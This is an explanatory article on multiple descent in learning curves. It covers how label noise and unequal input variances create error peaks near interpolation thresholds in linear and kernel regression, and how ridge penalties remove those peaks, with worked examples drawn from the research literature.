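# Multiple descent: how label noise puts several peaks in a learning curve

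## What it means for a learning curve to have several peaks

A learning curve plots a trained model's test error, its average error on examples not used in training, against either the number of training examples, n, or the size of the model, usually measured by its number of adjustable parameters, p. On some curves the error rises to a sharp peak and then falls, and in some settings it does this several times, which is called multiple descent. Errors in the training data often contribute substantially to this behaviour. It differs from the common expectation that error falls steadily as n grows, because more data should help, and follows a U shape as p grows, because a small model misses real patterns and a large one fits accidents of its training set.

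Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, keep the words "learning curve" for the sample axis and speak of a "feature curve" when the model grows. The looser usage, which covers both, is handy because the two graphs often show one and the same peak. What counts is the size of the sample relative to the size of the model. Suppose a model's error peaks when n is close to p. Someone who holds p at 1,000 and collects data will meet the peak near 1,000 examples, and someone who holds n at 1,000 and enlarges the model will meet it near 1,000 parameters. (Training time can serve as a further axis, mostly for deep networks.)

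A single unlucky training set can raise the error, but the peaks discussed here remain after averaging over many training sets. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, define the curve as R̄(n) = E[R(A(S))], where S is a random training set of n examples, A is the learning algorithm, R is the error of the trained model, and E is the average over all possible training sets from the same source. Experimenters approximate this average by training repeatedly on different samples.

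### Label noise

Label noise means errors in the labels, the answers that come with the training examples. When the labels are numbers, researchers usually model the noise by adding a random error, so that y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is a Gaussian (bell-curve) error with mean zero and variance σ². Some papers give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) sets σ² = 1/SNR, so its noisy setting of SNR = 0.2 means σ² = 5, five times the variance of the signal.

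When the answer is a class, such as "cat" or "truck", experimenters add noise by changing a share of the labels at random, but their methods differ. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, replace a label with a random wrong one. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) describes a scheme that draws the new label from all the classes, so it is sometimes correct. With ten classes, "20% noise" therefore means that 20% of labels are wrong under the first method and 18% under the second. The 2023 paper also notes that most of the common benchmark datasets already contain labelling mistakes, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). A curve with "0% noise" on such data is not quite noise-free.

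### Fitting the data exactly

A model's interpolation threshold is the point where it can only just fit every training example. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two adjustable parameters. Exactly one line passes through two points with different x, and in general no line passes through three, so the threshold is at n = 2 training examples. For linear regression with p parameters, the threshold is at n = p. A classifier with K classes needs more parameters to fit the same number of examples, because it produces K outputs per example. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained small networks on 4,000 MNIST digits in ten classes and found the threshold near 40,000 parameters.

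The same straight-line example shows why prediction error is high at the threshold. Suppose the true value of y is 0 everywhere, and the two training points are at x = 1 and x = 1.1, with label errors of +0.1 and −0.1. The only line that fits both points has slope −2 and predicts −1.9 at x = 2, so label errors of 0.1 cause a prediction error of 1.9. With fifty points, the best line could no longer fit each error, and most of the errors would cancel.

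A model with more parameters than it needs for an exact fit is overparameterised. Infinitely many parameter settings then fit the data, and the model's predictions on new inputs depend on which one training finds. Theoretical work usually uses the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and target 5, so the two weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit exactly, with sums of squares 25, 10 and 5. Every other exact fit has a sum above 5, so (1, 2) is the minimum-norm solution. For linear models, gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution without any added constraint.

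This choice is why the error can fall again past the threshold. Extra parameters allow more exact fits, including smoother ones with smaller coefficient norms. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten data points exactly with a model of 40 random features and then with one of 4,000. The norm of the coefficients was about 695 in the smaller model and about 159 in the larger, and the larger model's curve was visibly smoother.

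A ridge penalty makes the preference for small parameters explicit by adding λ times the sum of squared parameters to the squared error that training minimises. With one parameter w, one input x = 0.1 and a label of y = 0.1 whose true value is 0, the solution is w = xy/(x² + λ). At λ = 0 this gives w = 1, which is large only because a small label error is divided by a small input. At λ = 0.01 it gives 0.5, and at λ = 0.1 about 0.09. The case λ = 0 is called "ridgeless", and the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ shrinks to zero.

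### Bias and variance

A model trained on different training sets can make different predictions for the same test input. Bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the extra error from the scatter around that average. If the right answer is 3 and three training sets lead to predictions of 4, 5 and 6, the average prediction is 5, so the bias is 2 and the squared bias is 4. The variance is ⅔. The mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4⅔, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

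For linear regression with d inputs (so that p = d), Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, write the split exactly. The error beyond the unavoidable noise in the test label is

E[(xᵀ(A⁺A − I)β)²] + σ² E‖(Aᵀ)⁺x‖²

Here x is the test input, β holds the true parameters, A is the table of training inputs with one row per example, and I is the identity matrix. The pseudoinverse A⁺ turns a list of labels into the least-squares fit, or the minimum-norm fit when many fits are exact. The bias term on the left measures the part of β that the training inputs leave undetermined, and it is zero when there are fewer input features than examples. The variance term on the right is a multiple of σ², so it is zero without label noise.

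That result depends on what one averages over. Chen and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed when they split the error into bias and variance. Only the label noise varies, so it accounts for all of their variance. In a neural network, the random starting weights also differ from run to run, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that this variation can cause a peak even without label noise.

A hump in the variance does not always produce a peak in the total error. In the experiments of *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), bias fell steadily as the model grew, while variance rose and then fell. With clean labels, the hump was usually too small to outweigh the falling bias, so the total error fell steadily. Flipping labels raised the variance enough to create a peak in the total error.

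### Kernels, modes and wide networks

Kernel regression uses a similarity function, k(x, z), instead of a list of parameters. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and each training input, with weights that make the training predictions match the labels, or nearly match them if λ is above zero. Every kernel breaks down into modes, which are independent functions that each have a strength, or eigenvalue. The model can fit strong modes more easily than weak ones.

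In a simple example, a model has ten inputs, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let the kernel be the sum of all products xᵢzᵢ, plus 0.01 times the sum of all products xᵢxⱼzᵢzⱼ over pairs of inputs. Its modes are the ten single inputs, each of strength 1, and the 45 pairwise products, each of strength 0.01. Putting a given weight on a pair adds a hundred times as much to the squared kernel norm as putting it on a single input, so the model learns the single inputs first.

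A learning stage is the range of sample sizes in which the model learns a group of M equally strong modes, and it is measured by the number of samples per mode, s = n/M. At n = 20, the kernel above has s = 2 for the single inputs and about 0.44 for the pairs. The model therefore still can't learn most of any part of the target that depends on pairs, and this unlearned part acts as random error when the model fits the ten strong modes. The effective noise is the label noise plus this unlearned part. The weak modes also help by smoothing the fit. They add 45 × 0.01 = 0.45 to each example's similarity with itself and only small amounts of random sign to its similarity with other examples, which is nearly what a ridge penalty of 0.45 would do. The effective ridge is the explicit penalty plus this smoothing. Each group of modes can produce its own threshold near s = 1, which is one way for a curve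 to have several peaks.

Kernels also describe some neural networks. In a very wide network, each weight barely needs to change during training, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Training then amounts to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at those inputs. For the toy network f(x) = abx, with weights a and b, the gradient is (bx, ax) and the kernel is (a² + b²)xz. If the weights start at a = 1 and b = 2 and barely change, the kernel stays close to 5xz. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes this as a "lazy" regime, in which the network's internal features change little. Kernel results are only a guide to networks whose features do change.

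### Counting the peaks

"Double descent" is named for the two falls in the error, which have one peak between them. "Triple descent" means two peaks. Chen and colleagues define a local maximum at d as a point where L_d, the error of a model on d inputs, is larger than both of its neighbours. They set L₀ to minus infinity so that a curve that falls from the start has a maximum at d = 1. The number of descents is then the number of local maxima, including any at d = 1.

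The names do not always follow the formal rule. d'Ascoli and colleagues note in a footnote that their "triple descent" curves have two peaks, but that in most cases the error does not fall before the first peak. Such a curve has only two descents, so under the formal rule it would be a double descent. Counting interior peaks, those away from the left-hand edge of the graph, avoids this confusion. One interior peak means double descent, two mean triple descent, and more than two mean multiple descent.

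Counting the peaks in a learning curve does not show what causes them. *Triple descent in quantum linear regression* (2026) studies models whose input features come from a finite number of quantum measurements. One peak arises when the measurement first captures complete information about the quantum state, and the other arises when the number of possible outcomes equals the number of training states. This latter peak comes from noise in the features, and the labels play no special part in it.

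### Where the idea came from

Loog and colleagues trace the single peak to 1989, when Vallet and co-workers showed it in experiments with minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data. Opper and co-workers supplied a first theory in 1990, and in 2000 Duin published feature curves on real data with the same shape. Mostly specialists followed the subject until Belkin and colleagues coined "double descent" in a paper first posted in 2018 and published in 2019. They showed the pattern in random-feature models, small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. With 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 random features, which is right at the threshold, the classifier had no predictive ability. With many more features, it beat every model below the threshold. Belkin and colleagues also suggested that earlier researchers may have overlooked the effect, which prompted Loog and colleagues to write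 their letter.

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, proved an upper bound on the error of ridgeless kernel regression that rises and falls repeatedly, with peaks near whole-number powers of the input dimension. Peaks in an upper bound do not prove that the error itself has peaks, and they left a matching lower bound open, though in their simulations the variance peaked where the bound does. A year later, Chen and colleagues proved that the error itself can have several peaks in linear regression. They hold n fixed and reveal new inputs one at a time. Past the threshold, an input drawn from a bell curve can make the error fall, and one drawn from a suitable three-humped mixture can make it rise, so the inputs can be chosen to produce as many peaks as desired. In the simplest version the true parameters are all zero, so the labels are pure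 noise and the whole curve is variance.

Chen and colleagues add that such elaborate curves are rare in practice. The best survey of ordinary practice is *LCDB 1.1*, in which Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) computed sample-wise curves for two dozen standard learning methods on 72 curated datasets. They detected a peak in 4.4% of curves when the inputs were not rescaled. This alone is weak evidence, since their tests allow up to 5% false alarms. But the peaks clustered in particular methods, including linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier, whose peak fell near n = d, as theory predicts. For large language models, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies, possibly because normal training includes enough regularisation to suppress it.

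### What noise has to do with it

A learning curve peaks only when the data contain something the model cannot express, which the fit then amplifies. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) show this in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, where they reconstruct maps of sea-surface temperature from up to 200 sensors using 100 basic patterns. Without a ridge-type penalty, the error spikes around 100 sensors if the readings contain either measurement noise or real temperature variation that belongs to the omitted patterns. When they remove both, 100 sensors reconstruct the map perfectly. Adding the penalty removes the spike in every case they tried.

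Label noise is one possible source of a peak among others, and Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that it is the fundamental one. They imagine replacing random label errors with errors that follow a fixed rule too intricate for the model to detect. The rule is reversible, so an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy, but they would still expect the same peak. They see added noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the model and the data.

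Label noise may create a peak, enlarge it, or have no effect on it, and its role may differ from peak to peak. In a solvable model, one can set the noise variance σ² to 0 and check whether the peak remains. With real data, one compares results from flipped labels with results from the original labels, which already contain some mistakes.

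## Linear regression with equal input directions: one peak, made by noise

Linear regression on inputs that vary equally in every direction is the simplest model for testing whether the peak remains without label noise. Each input x has M independent components with mean zero and variance one, and its label is y = β·x + ε, where ε has variance σ². The model has one parameter per component, so M is both the input dimension d and the number of parameters p. Error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value β·x, excluding noise in the test label. The squares of the true parameters β add up to one, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

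For the minimum-norm solution with no ridge penalty, the error at s = n/M examples per component is, for large M,

(1 − s) + σ²s/(1 − s) when s < 1

σ²/(s − 1) when s > 1

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived this formula with a method from statistical physics, and Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, derived it from random matrix theory. The term 1 − s is the part of the target that the model has not learned. The terms with σ² are the error caused by label noise.

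| s | Unlearned target (total error if σ² = 0) | Damage from noise (σ² = 0.2) | Total error (σ² = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 19.8 | 19.81 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without noise, the error has no peak. It falls in a straight line to zero at s = 1 and stays there, because M clean examples determine M parameters exactly. With σ² = 0.2, the error falls from 1 to about 0.69 near s = 0.55, then climbs without limit as s approaches 1. Between s = 0.8 and s = 1.2, the model does worse than one that always predicts zero. The error returns to 0.69 only at s ≈ 1.29. For M = 1,000, a model trained on 553 examples therefore needs more than 700 additional examples to reach a lower error.

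Before the peak, the error is lowest at s = 1 − σ. If σ² is 1 or more, the error rises from the first example onwards. Lower noise moves the lowest point closer to the threshold but does not remove the peak. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, simulated M = 1,000 with σ² = 0.01, averaged 50 trials at each sample size, and found a sharp peak at n = 1,000. By the formula, the error before the peak in that setting is lowest at n = 900, where it is 0.19, and it rises back to 1 by n = 990.

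### Why a small label error becomes a large coefficient

The training inputs form a table X with one row per example. Its singular values measure how much the inputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the inputs have coordinates z₁, …, zₙ along one of these directions, the singular value γ for that direction is the square root of z₁² + … + zₙ². The least-squares coefficient for that direction is the sum of zᵢyᵢ over the examples, divided by γ², where yᵢ is the label of example i. Label noise of variance σ² gives this coefficient a random error of variance σ²/γ². With σ = 0.1, the coefficient is typically off by 0.01 when γ = 10 and by 10 when γ = 0.01.

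Summed over all directions, the noise adds σ² times the sum of 1/γ² to the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that an exact fit near the threshold amplifies the noise because it has to divide by very small singular values. The true parameters are not amplified, because without noise the minimum-norm solution is the projection of β onto the directions that the training inputs span, and a projection is never longer than the original vector.

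Nakkiran explains the small singular values by considering the effect of adding one example. Suppose 999 training inputs in 1,000 dimensions each lie along a different axis and have the typical length of √1000, or about 31.6. All 999 singular values are then 31.6, and the sum of 1/γ² is about 1. A random 1,000th input also has a squared length of about 1,000, but about 999 of that lies in directions the earlier inputs already cover, and only about 1 lies in the new direction. The model has to use that small component to fit the new label. The smallest singular value drops to about 0.7 and the sum of 1/γ² rises to about 3, so one example triples the error caused by noise. The jump is larger in a real sample, because the first 999 inputs overlap and some of their singular values are already small.

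The same reasoning gives a formula for F, the average sum of 1/γ² after n examples. The next input has an average squared length of M − n outside the directions already covered, and Nakkiran shows that it raises F by about (1 + F)/(M − n). As n grows, the numerator increases and the denominator decreases. For large M the solution is F = s/(1 − s). This derivation replaces a random quantity by its average, but Hastie and co-workers had already proved the same limit rigorously. Past the threshold, new examples can only strengthen directions that the data already cover, and F = 1/(s − 1).

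In both cases, the noise variance is multiplied by the smaller of n and M divided by the difference between them. With M = 1,000, this factor is 9 at n = 900, 99 at n = 990 and 10 at n = 1,100. The curve has only one peak because the inputs have equal variance in all directions, whereas inputs with unequal variances can produce several. Canatar and colleagues find the same formula within each learning stage of some kernels.

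### Fixed data and a growing model

Zhao gives the result for a fixed sample size n and a growing p. Below the threshold the error is σ²p/(n − p), and above it the error is (1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n). With n = 1,000 and σ² = 0.2, the error is 0.2 at p = 500, 1.8 at p = 900, 2.09 at p = 1,100 and 0.7 at p = 2,000. As p grows without limit, the fixed sample covers an ever smaller share of the directions, so the error tends to 1, the error of always predicting zero.

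The target here changes along with p, so these numbers do not quite describe someone enlarging a model. The target has 500 components at p = 500 and 2,000 at p = 2,000, and the model always has access to all of them. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) studies a more realistic setup, in which the target depends on a fixed number D of directions and a model of size p uses a random p-dimensional projection of the input. The directions that the model misses raise the effective noise from σ² to σ² + (1 − p/D).

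Suppose D = 1,000, n = 200, and the labels have no noise. Putting the effective noise into the formula and adding the part of the target that the model cannot capture gives an error of 1.8 at p = 100, 16.2 at p = 190, 1.4 at p = 400 and 0.8 at p = 1,000. So the error peaks at p = n even without label noise, and the largest model has the lowest error. If the labels had noise of variance 0.2, the effective noise at the threshold would be 1.0, and label noise would account for a fifth of it. When n varies instead and the model is full-sized (p = D), label noise is the only cause of the peak.

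### The divergence is all variance

Averaged over many training sets, the fit is s times the true function below the threshold and equals the true function above it. The squared bias is therefore (1 − s)² below the threshold and zero above it. The variance below the threshold is s(1 − s) + σ²s/(1 − s). At s = 0.9 and σ² = 0.2, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 1.89, of which 0.09 comes from the choice of training inputs and 1.8 from the noise.

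The term s(1 − s) exists because different samples cover different directions. It rises to a maximum of 0.25 at s = 0.5, but the bias falls fast enough that the two add up to the straight line 1 − s. Only the noise term grows without limit.

Canatar and colleagues checked this with M = 800 independent Gaussian inputs, a linear target and 15 training sets per point. Without noise, the measured error fell along the straight line and the variance peaked at s = 0.5. With σ² = 0.2, the bias still fell smoothly to zero, but the variance rose sharply at s = 1. The measurements closely followed the theoretical curves in both cases, although the theory strictly applies only to infinite M.

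Zhao, like Chen and colleagues, holds the training inputs fixed and so counts all of 1 − s as bias. This choice doesn't change the noise term. Atanasov and colleagues divide the variance further, into a part from the choice of inputs, a part from the noise alone, and a part from the two together. The part from the noise alone is zero, because if we held the label errors fixed and averaged over all possible inputs, their effects would cancel. Label noise therefore adds error only in combination with the particular inputs in the training set.

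Averaging B models fitted to separate training sets divides the variance by B and leaves the bias unchanged, which lowers the peak but does not remove it. At s = 0.9 and σ² = 0.2, averaging ten models reduces the error from 1.9 to about 0.2. However, a single model fitted to all ten training sets, which together contain 9M examples, would have an error of 0.025.

### How much ridge it takes

With a ridge penalty, the fit divides by γ² + λ instead of γ². Canatar and colleagues give the error for any λ:

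error = (κ² + σ²s) / ((κ + s)² − s)

κ = ½[1 + λ − s + √((1 + λ − s)² + 4λs)]

Here λ is the penalty for inputs scaled to variance 1/M. With M = 1,000, λ = 0.2 is equivalent to a penalty of 200 for inputs with variance one. At λ = 0, κ equals 1 − s below the threshold and 0 above it, so the formula reduces to the ridgeless one.

Even a very small penalty makes a great difference. With σ² = 0.2 and λ = 0.01, the peak is no longer infinite but reaches about 0.955, near s = 0.99. It disappears altogether once λ is large enough for the noise. The error rises somewhere along the curve only if

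σ² > g(λ) when λ < 1, or σ² > 2λ + 1 when λ ≥ 1

where g(λ) = 3λ[3λ + 2 − 2√(1 + λ)·√(9λ + 1)·cos θ] and θ = ⅓[π + arctan(8√λ / (9λ(3λ + 2) − 1))], with the arctangent between 0 and π. The threshold noise level is about 0.077 at λ = 0.01, 0.2 at λ = 0.029, 0.575 at λ = 0.1, and 3 at λ = 1. If σ² is greater than 2λ + 1, the error rises from the first example. Between the two limits, which happens only for λ below 1, it falls first and then rises to a peak.

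At σ² = 0.2, a λ of about 0.029 is enough to remove the peak. It is still far from the best choice, because the error barely falls between s = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and s = 0.9, where it is 0.60. The best choice at every sample size is λ = σ². Compared with no ridge, λ = 0.2 lowers the error from 0.7 to 0.62 at s = 0.5, from 1.9 to 0.40 at s = 0.9, from 19.81 to 0.36 at s = 0.99, and from 0.2 to 0.15 at s = 2, so most of the gain is near the threshold. On clean labels the same penalty increases the error, which is 0.22 at s = 1, where the ridgeless fit is exactly right.

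Canatar and colleagues work with very large M. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for any finite n and d and any fixed true parameters, the error never rises as n grows if the best ridge penalty is used. For inputs with variance one, the best penalty is dσ²/‖β‖². In their example with d = 500, σ = 0.5 and ‖β‖ = 1, this penalty is 125, and it removes the peak that appears at n = 500 without ridge.

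At the best penalty, the error is the noise in the test label plus the average of a sum with one term per direction, σ²/(γ² + dσ²/‖β‖²), where γ is the direction's singular value. The proof uses the fact that a new example can raise singular values but never lower them, if directions not yet covered count as having γ = 0. Every term therefore shrinks or stays the same. Without the constant in the denominator, a direction whose γ rises from 0 to a tiny positive value would go from adding no noise to adding a huge amount.

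Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that any penalty larger than the best one gives a learning curve that never rises, so a penalty that is too large is safer than one that is too small. In their random-projection set-up, the best ridge penalty also removes the peak that appears as the model grows, including the part due to missing directions.

The best penalty depends on σ², which one rarely knows. One can instead tune λ on held-out data, or estimate the test error from the training data alone. Atanasov and colleagues show that the error on new noisy labels is close to the training error times (κ/λ)², and that the training inputs are enough to estimate κ. With σ² = 0.2, λ = 0.01 and s = 0.99, the training error is below 0.01, but κ/λ is 11. Multiplying the training error by 121 gives about 1.155, which is the test error of 0.955 plus the 0.2 of noise in the test labels. In simulations with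 λ = 0.001, this estimate followed the true error closely.

The guarantee for the best ridge depends on the noise being equally strong everywhere. Nakkiran and colleagues built a counterexample with two input directions. With probability 0.98 an example lies along the first direction and has the label 1, and with probability 0.02 it lies along the second and has the label +20 or −20 at random. The best penalty is zero for the first direction and infinite for the second, but ridge regression uses a single λ for both. With the best λ for each sample size, the test error is below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two. Noise in the test labels accounts for 8 of the error in both cases, so the second example raises the avoidable error by about a seventh.

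### Heavy tails and outliers

The ridgeless formula depends on the noise only through its variance. Zhao's derivation of the noise term assumes that the label errors are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, but not that they follow a bell curve. Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are more common than under a bell curve, therefore gives the same average error as bell-curve noise with the same finite variance, though results for single training sets may vary more. If the variance is infinite, the average error is infinite at every sample size, even with ridge, because a ridge prediction is still a weighted sum of the labels.

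Gross errors in some of the training labels can remove the first fall in the curve. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated regressions with 50 training examples and between 5 and 5,000 inputs, of which 20 affected the label. Werner added 100 to the labels of 10%, 25% or 50% of the training examples, kept the test data clean, and repeated each setting 500 times. Without these outliers, and with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or 5, the error of the minimum-norm fit was lowest at 20 inputs, peaked at 50 (p = n), and then fell again. With them, the error rose from the smallest model to the peak, which stayed at p = n, and then fell. Outliers in the inputs, instead of the labels, barely affected the curve.

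This is expected from the formula. Adding 100 to a tenth of the labels makes the average squared label error 0.1 × 100² = 1,000. The target has a variance of only about 20 if its 20 coefficients are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise is therefore about fifty times as strong as the signal, and each extra input adds more error from noise than it removes by fitting the target. The noise term is already about 111 at p = 5 and rises to about 667 at p = 20.

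At 5,000 inputs, training on corrupted labels gave an error comparable to training on clean ones. Werner reports that the minimum-norm fit did better there than methods designed to resist outliers, and calls it surprisingly robust, which seems too generous, at least for independent inputs with mean zero. With 50 examples and 5,000 equally strong inputs, the minimum-norm fit recovers on average about 1% of the target, so its predictions are close to zero whatever the labels are. By the formula, its error is roughly 20 with clean labels and 30 with a tenth of them corrupted, compared with 20 for always predicting zero. When Werner shifted the inputs to a mean of 5, the error on corrupted labels settled after the peak at about the level of the smallest models.

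The outlier-resistant methods changed the peak in different ways. The Huber loss, which grows in proportion to a large misfit instead of to its square, kept the minimum at 20 inputs when 10% of the labels were corrupted and the signal was stronger than the ordinary noise. But with 200 examples and outliers of 10,000, its error rose beyond 20 inputs and had not come down by 4,000, at corruption rates of 10% and 25%. Sparse least trimmed squares picks out the half of the examples that look cleanest. A minimum-norm fit to those 25 examples showed no clear peak when 10% or 25% of the labels were corrupted, but at 50% it peaked at 20 inputs, close to the new interpolation threshold of 25.

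## Linear regression with strong and weak input directions

When every input direction has the same variance, the ridgeless error has a single peak at n = M, and only label noise can produce it. Unequal variances can add peaks, some of which need no label noise. In their work on optimal regularisation, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues gave an example with 15 strong inputs of variance 10 and 15 weak inputs of variance 1. As the sample grows, the ridgeless error peaks at n = 15, where the number of examples equals the number of strong inputs, and again at n = 30, the familiar peak where it equals the number of parameters.

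### Why the strong inputs reach their threshold first

The minimum-norm solution relies more on strong inputs because they need smaller coefficients. Suppose the only training example has a strong input of 3.16 and a weak input of 1, each one standard deviation above its mean, and a label of 11. The minimum-norm weights are (3.16, 1), so the strong input contributes 10 of the 11 and the weak input 1. The sum of squared weights is 11. It would be 12.1 with the strong input alone and 121 with the weak input alone.

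With fewer than 15 examples, the strong inputs can therefore account for most of every label, and the model behaves almost as if it had only 15 parameters. At n = 15, these parameters can only just fit all the labels without the weak inputs. The table of strong inputs then has some very small singular values, for the reason given in the previous section. The strong inputs cannot explain the label noise or the part of the target that depends on the weak inputs, and the fit divides both by these small values.

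Beyond n = 15, the examples outnumber the strong coefficients, and the errors in those coefficients begin to average out. The model has to use the weak inputs to fit the rest of the labels. Determining the 15 strong coefficients uses up about 15 examples, which leaves about n − 15 for the 15 weak ones. The weak inputs reach their own threshold when n − 15 = 15, or n = 30.

### Effective noise and effective ridge

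Atanasov and colleagues give a formula for the error with any set of input variances. Let vᵢ be the variance of input i and βᵢ its true coefficient. The formula depends on a cut-off variance c, which solves

c · (n − Σ vᵢ/(vᵢ + c)) = λ

The model has largely learned the inputs whose variance is far above c, and has learned almost nothing about those far below it. With no ridge penalty and fewer examples than inputs, the condition is simply Σ vᵢ/(vᵢ + c) = n. Each input then counts as some fraction of a learned parameter, and the fractions add up to the number of examples. Rearranged slightly, the error is

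error = (U + σ²)/(1 − q) − σ²

U = Σ vᵢβᵢ² · c²/(vᵢ + c)²

q = (1/n) · Σ vᵢ²/(vᵢ + c)²

U is the squared bias, the part of the target that the average fitted model misses. The factor 1/(1 − q) is an amplification, which grows large near a threshold, where q approaches 1. It multiplies U and σ² alike, so the unlearned target does the same damage as label noise of equal variance. (The final −σ² appears because the error excludes noise in the test label.)

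While the model is learning the strong block, c is well above the weak variance, which has two consequences. The ratio c/(vᵢ + c) is close to 1 for every weak input, so nearly all of the target variance that the weak block carries remains in U. Adding this to σ² gives the effective noise. Also, vᵢ/(vᵢ + c) is close to vᵢ/c for every weak input, and the condition for c turns into

c · (n − Σ vᵢ/(vᵢ + c), strong inputs only) ≈ λ + total variance of the weak inputs

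This is the condition for a model that has only the strong inputs and a larger penalty. The right-hand side is that penalty, called the effective ridge. In the example it is 15 × 1 = 15 even though λ is zero, so a ridgeless fit to all 30 inputs resembles a ridge fit to the strong inputs alone with a penalty of 15. The first peak is finite because the fit divides by γ² + 15 instead of γ², where γ is a singular value of the strong inputs. At n = 30 there is no weaker block to add to the penalty, so label noise makes the second peak infinite.

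The approximation is rough here because there are few weak inputs and their variance is only ten times smaller than that of the strong inputs. It becomes accurate when the weak inputs are far weaker and far more numerous. The full formula doesn't require this separation between strong and weak inputs, but it is exact only in the limit of many inputs. The table applies the full formula to input variances of 10 and 1, with no ridge penalty and a target of variance 1 that depends only on the weak inputs.

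| n | Cut-off c | Amplification 1/(1 − q) | Error, σ² = 0 | Error, σ² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.1 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 3.9 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 6.8 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 29 | 0.06 | 30.7 | 0.11 | 1.60 |

The first peak can occur without label noise. With σ² = 0, the error rises from 1 to about 1.6 near n = 13, then falls to zero at n = 30 and stays there. Label noise of variance 0.05 contributes only 0.09 to the error of 1.67 at n = 15, but nearly all of the error at n = 29. Amplification is much greater at the second threshold, and by then the model has learned almost all of the target, so there is little to amplify besides label noise.

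At this variance ratio and without label noise, the first peak appears only if the weak inputs account for more than about half of the target's variance. If all 30 true coefficients are equal, the strong inputs account for ten elevenths of that variance, and the error falls steadily through n = 15.

Label noise alone is also not enough to produce a separate first peak here. Its variance is multiplied by 0.93 at n = 10, 1.74 at n = 15 and 2.86 at n = 20, with no dip after the strong threshold. With variances 100 and 1, the multiplier rises to about 5.2 near n = 16, falls to 4.4 at n = 20 and then climbs again. The effective noise from the weak block shrinks as the model learns that block, which helps the error to fall after n = 15. Label noise does not shrink, so it produces a separate first peak only when the variances of the two blocks are further apart.

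Atanasov and colleagues plot a larger case without label noise, with 10 inputs of variance 1, 100 of variance 0.01 and 10,000 of variance 0.00001. The target has larger coefficients on the weaker inputs. The curve still has multiple descents, and they attribute the rise entirely to variance from the choice of training inputs. Chen and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed, so under their convention the same rise would count entirely as bias. Classifying a peak as variance therefore doesn't establish whether label noise caused it.

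### Widely separated variances

When the variances differ by orders of magnitude, the peaks become sharp, and there is one for each widely separated scale. Mel and Ganguli (2021), in *A Theory of High Dimensional Regression with Arbitrary Correlations*, studied inputs in which half the directions have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 0.01, so the variances are 10,000 times apart. With a ridge penalty close to zero, the error peaks when the number of examples, n, is half the number of inputs, d, and again when n equals d. With three equal blocks of standard deviation 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, it peaks when n is one third of d, two thirds of d, and d. Simulated regressions with 100 inputs and between 10 and 200 examples closely matched both theoretical curves.

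Mel and Ganguli trace the peaks to the singular values of the training inputs. When n is below d and there is no ridge penalty, the amplification 1/(1 − q) equals 1 + (standard deviation/mean)², where the standard deviation and mean are taken over the reciprocals 1/γ². If there are four reciprocals and all are 1, the amplification is 1. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 9, their mean is 3, their variance is 12, and the amplification is 1 + 12/9, or about 2.3. The error is therefore high when the singular values are very uneven.

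The squared singular values form one cluster per scale, and each cluster appears only when the sample is large enough. With 50 strong and 50 weak inputs, a sample of 30 produces only the strong cluster. As n approaches 50, this cluster develops a long tail towards zero, and its smallest values have very large reciprocals. Once n passes 50, a second cluster appears around the weak variance, and it develops the same kind of tail as n approaches 100.

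A suitable ridge penalty removes all of these peaks. When Mel and Ganguli chose the best λ at each sample size, the error always fell as the sample grew, although the curve had a kink near the first threshold, where the best penalty changes suddenly. With few examples, a large penalty reduces the effect of noise on the strong coefficients and does little harm, because the model could not have learned the weak inputs anyway. With many examples, the same penalty would keep the model from learning the weak inputs, so the best value drops to the scale of the weak variance.

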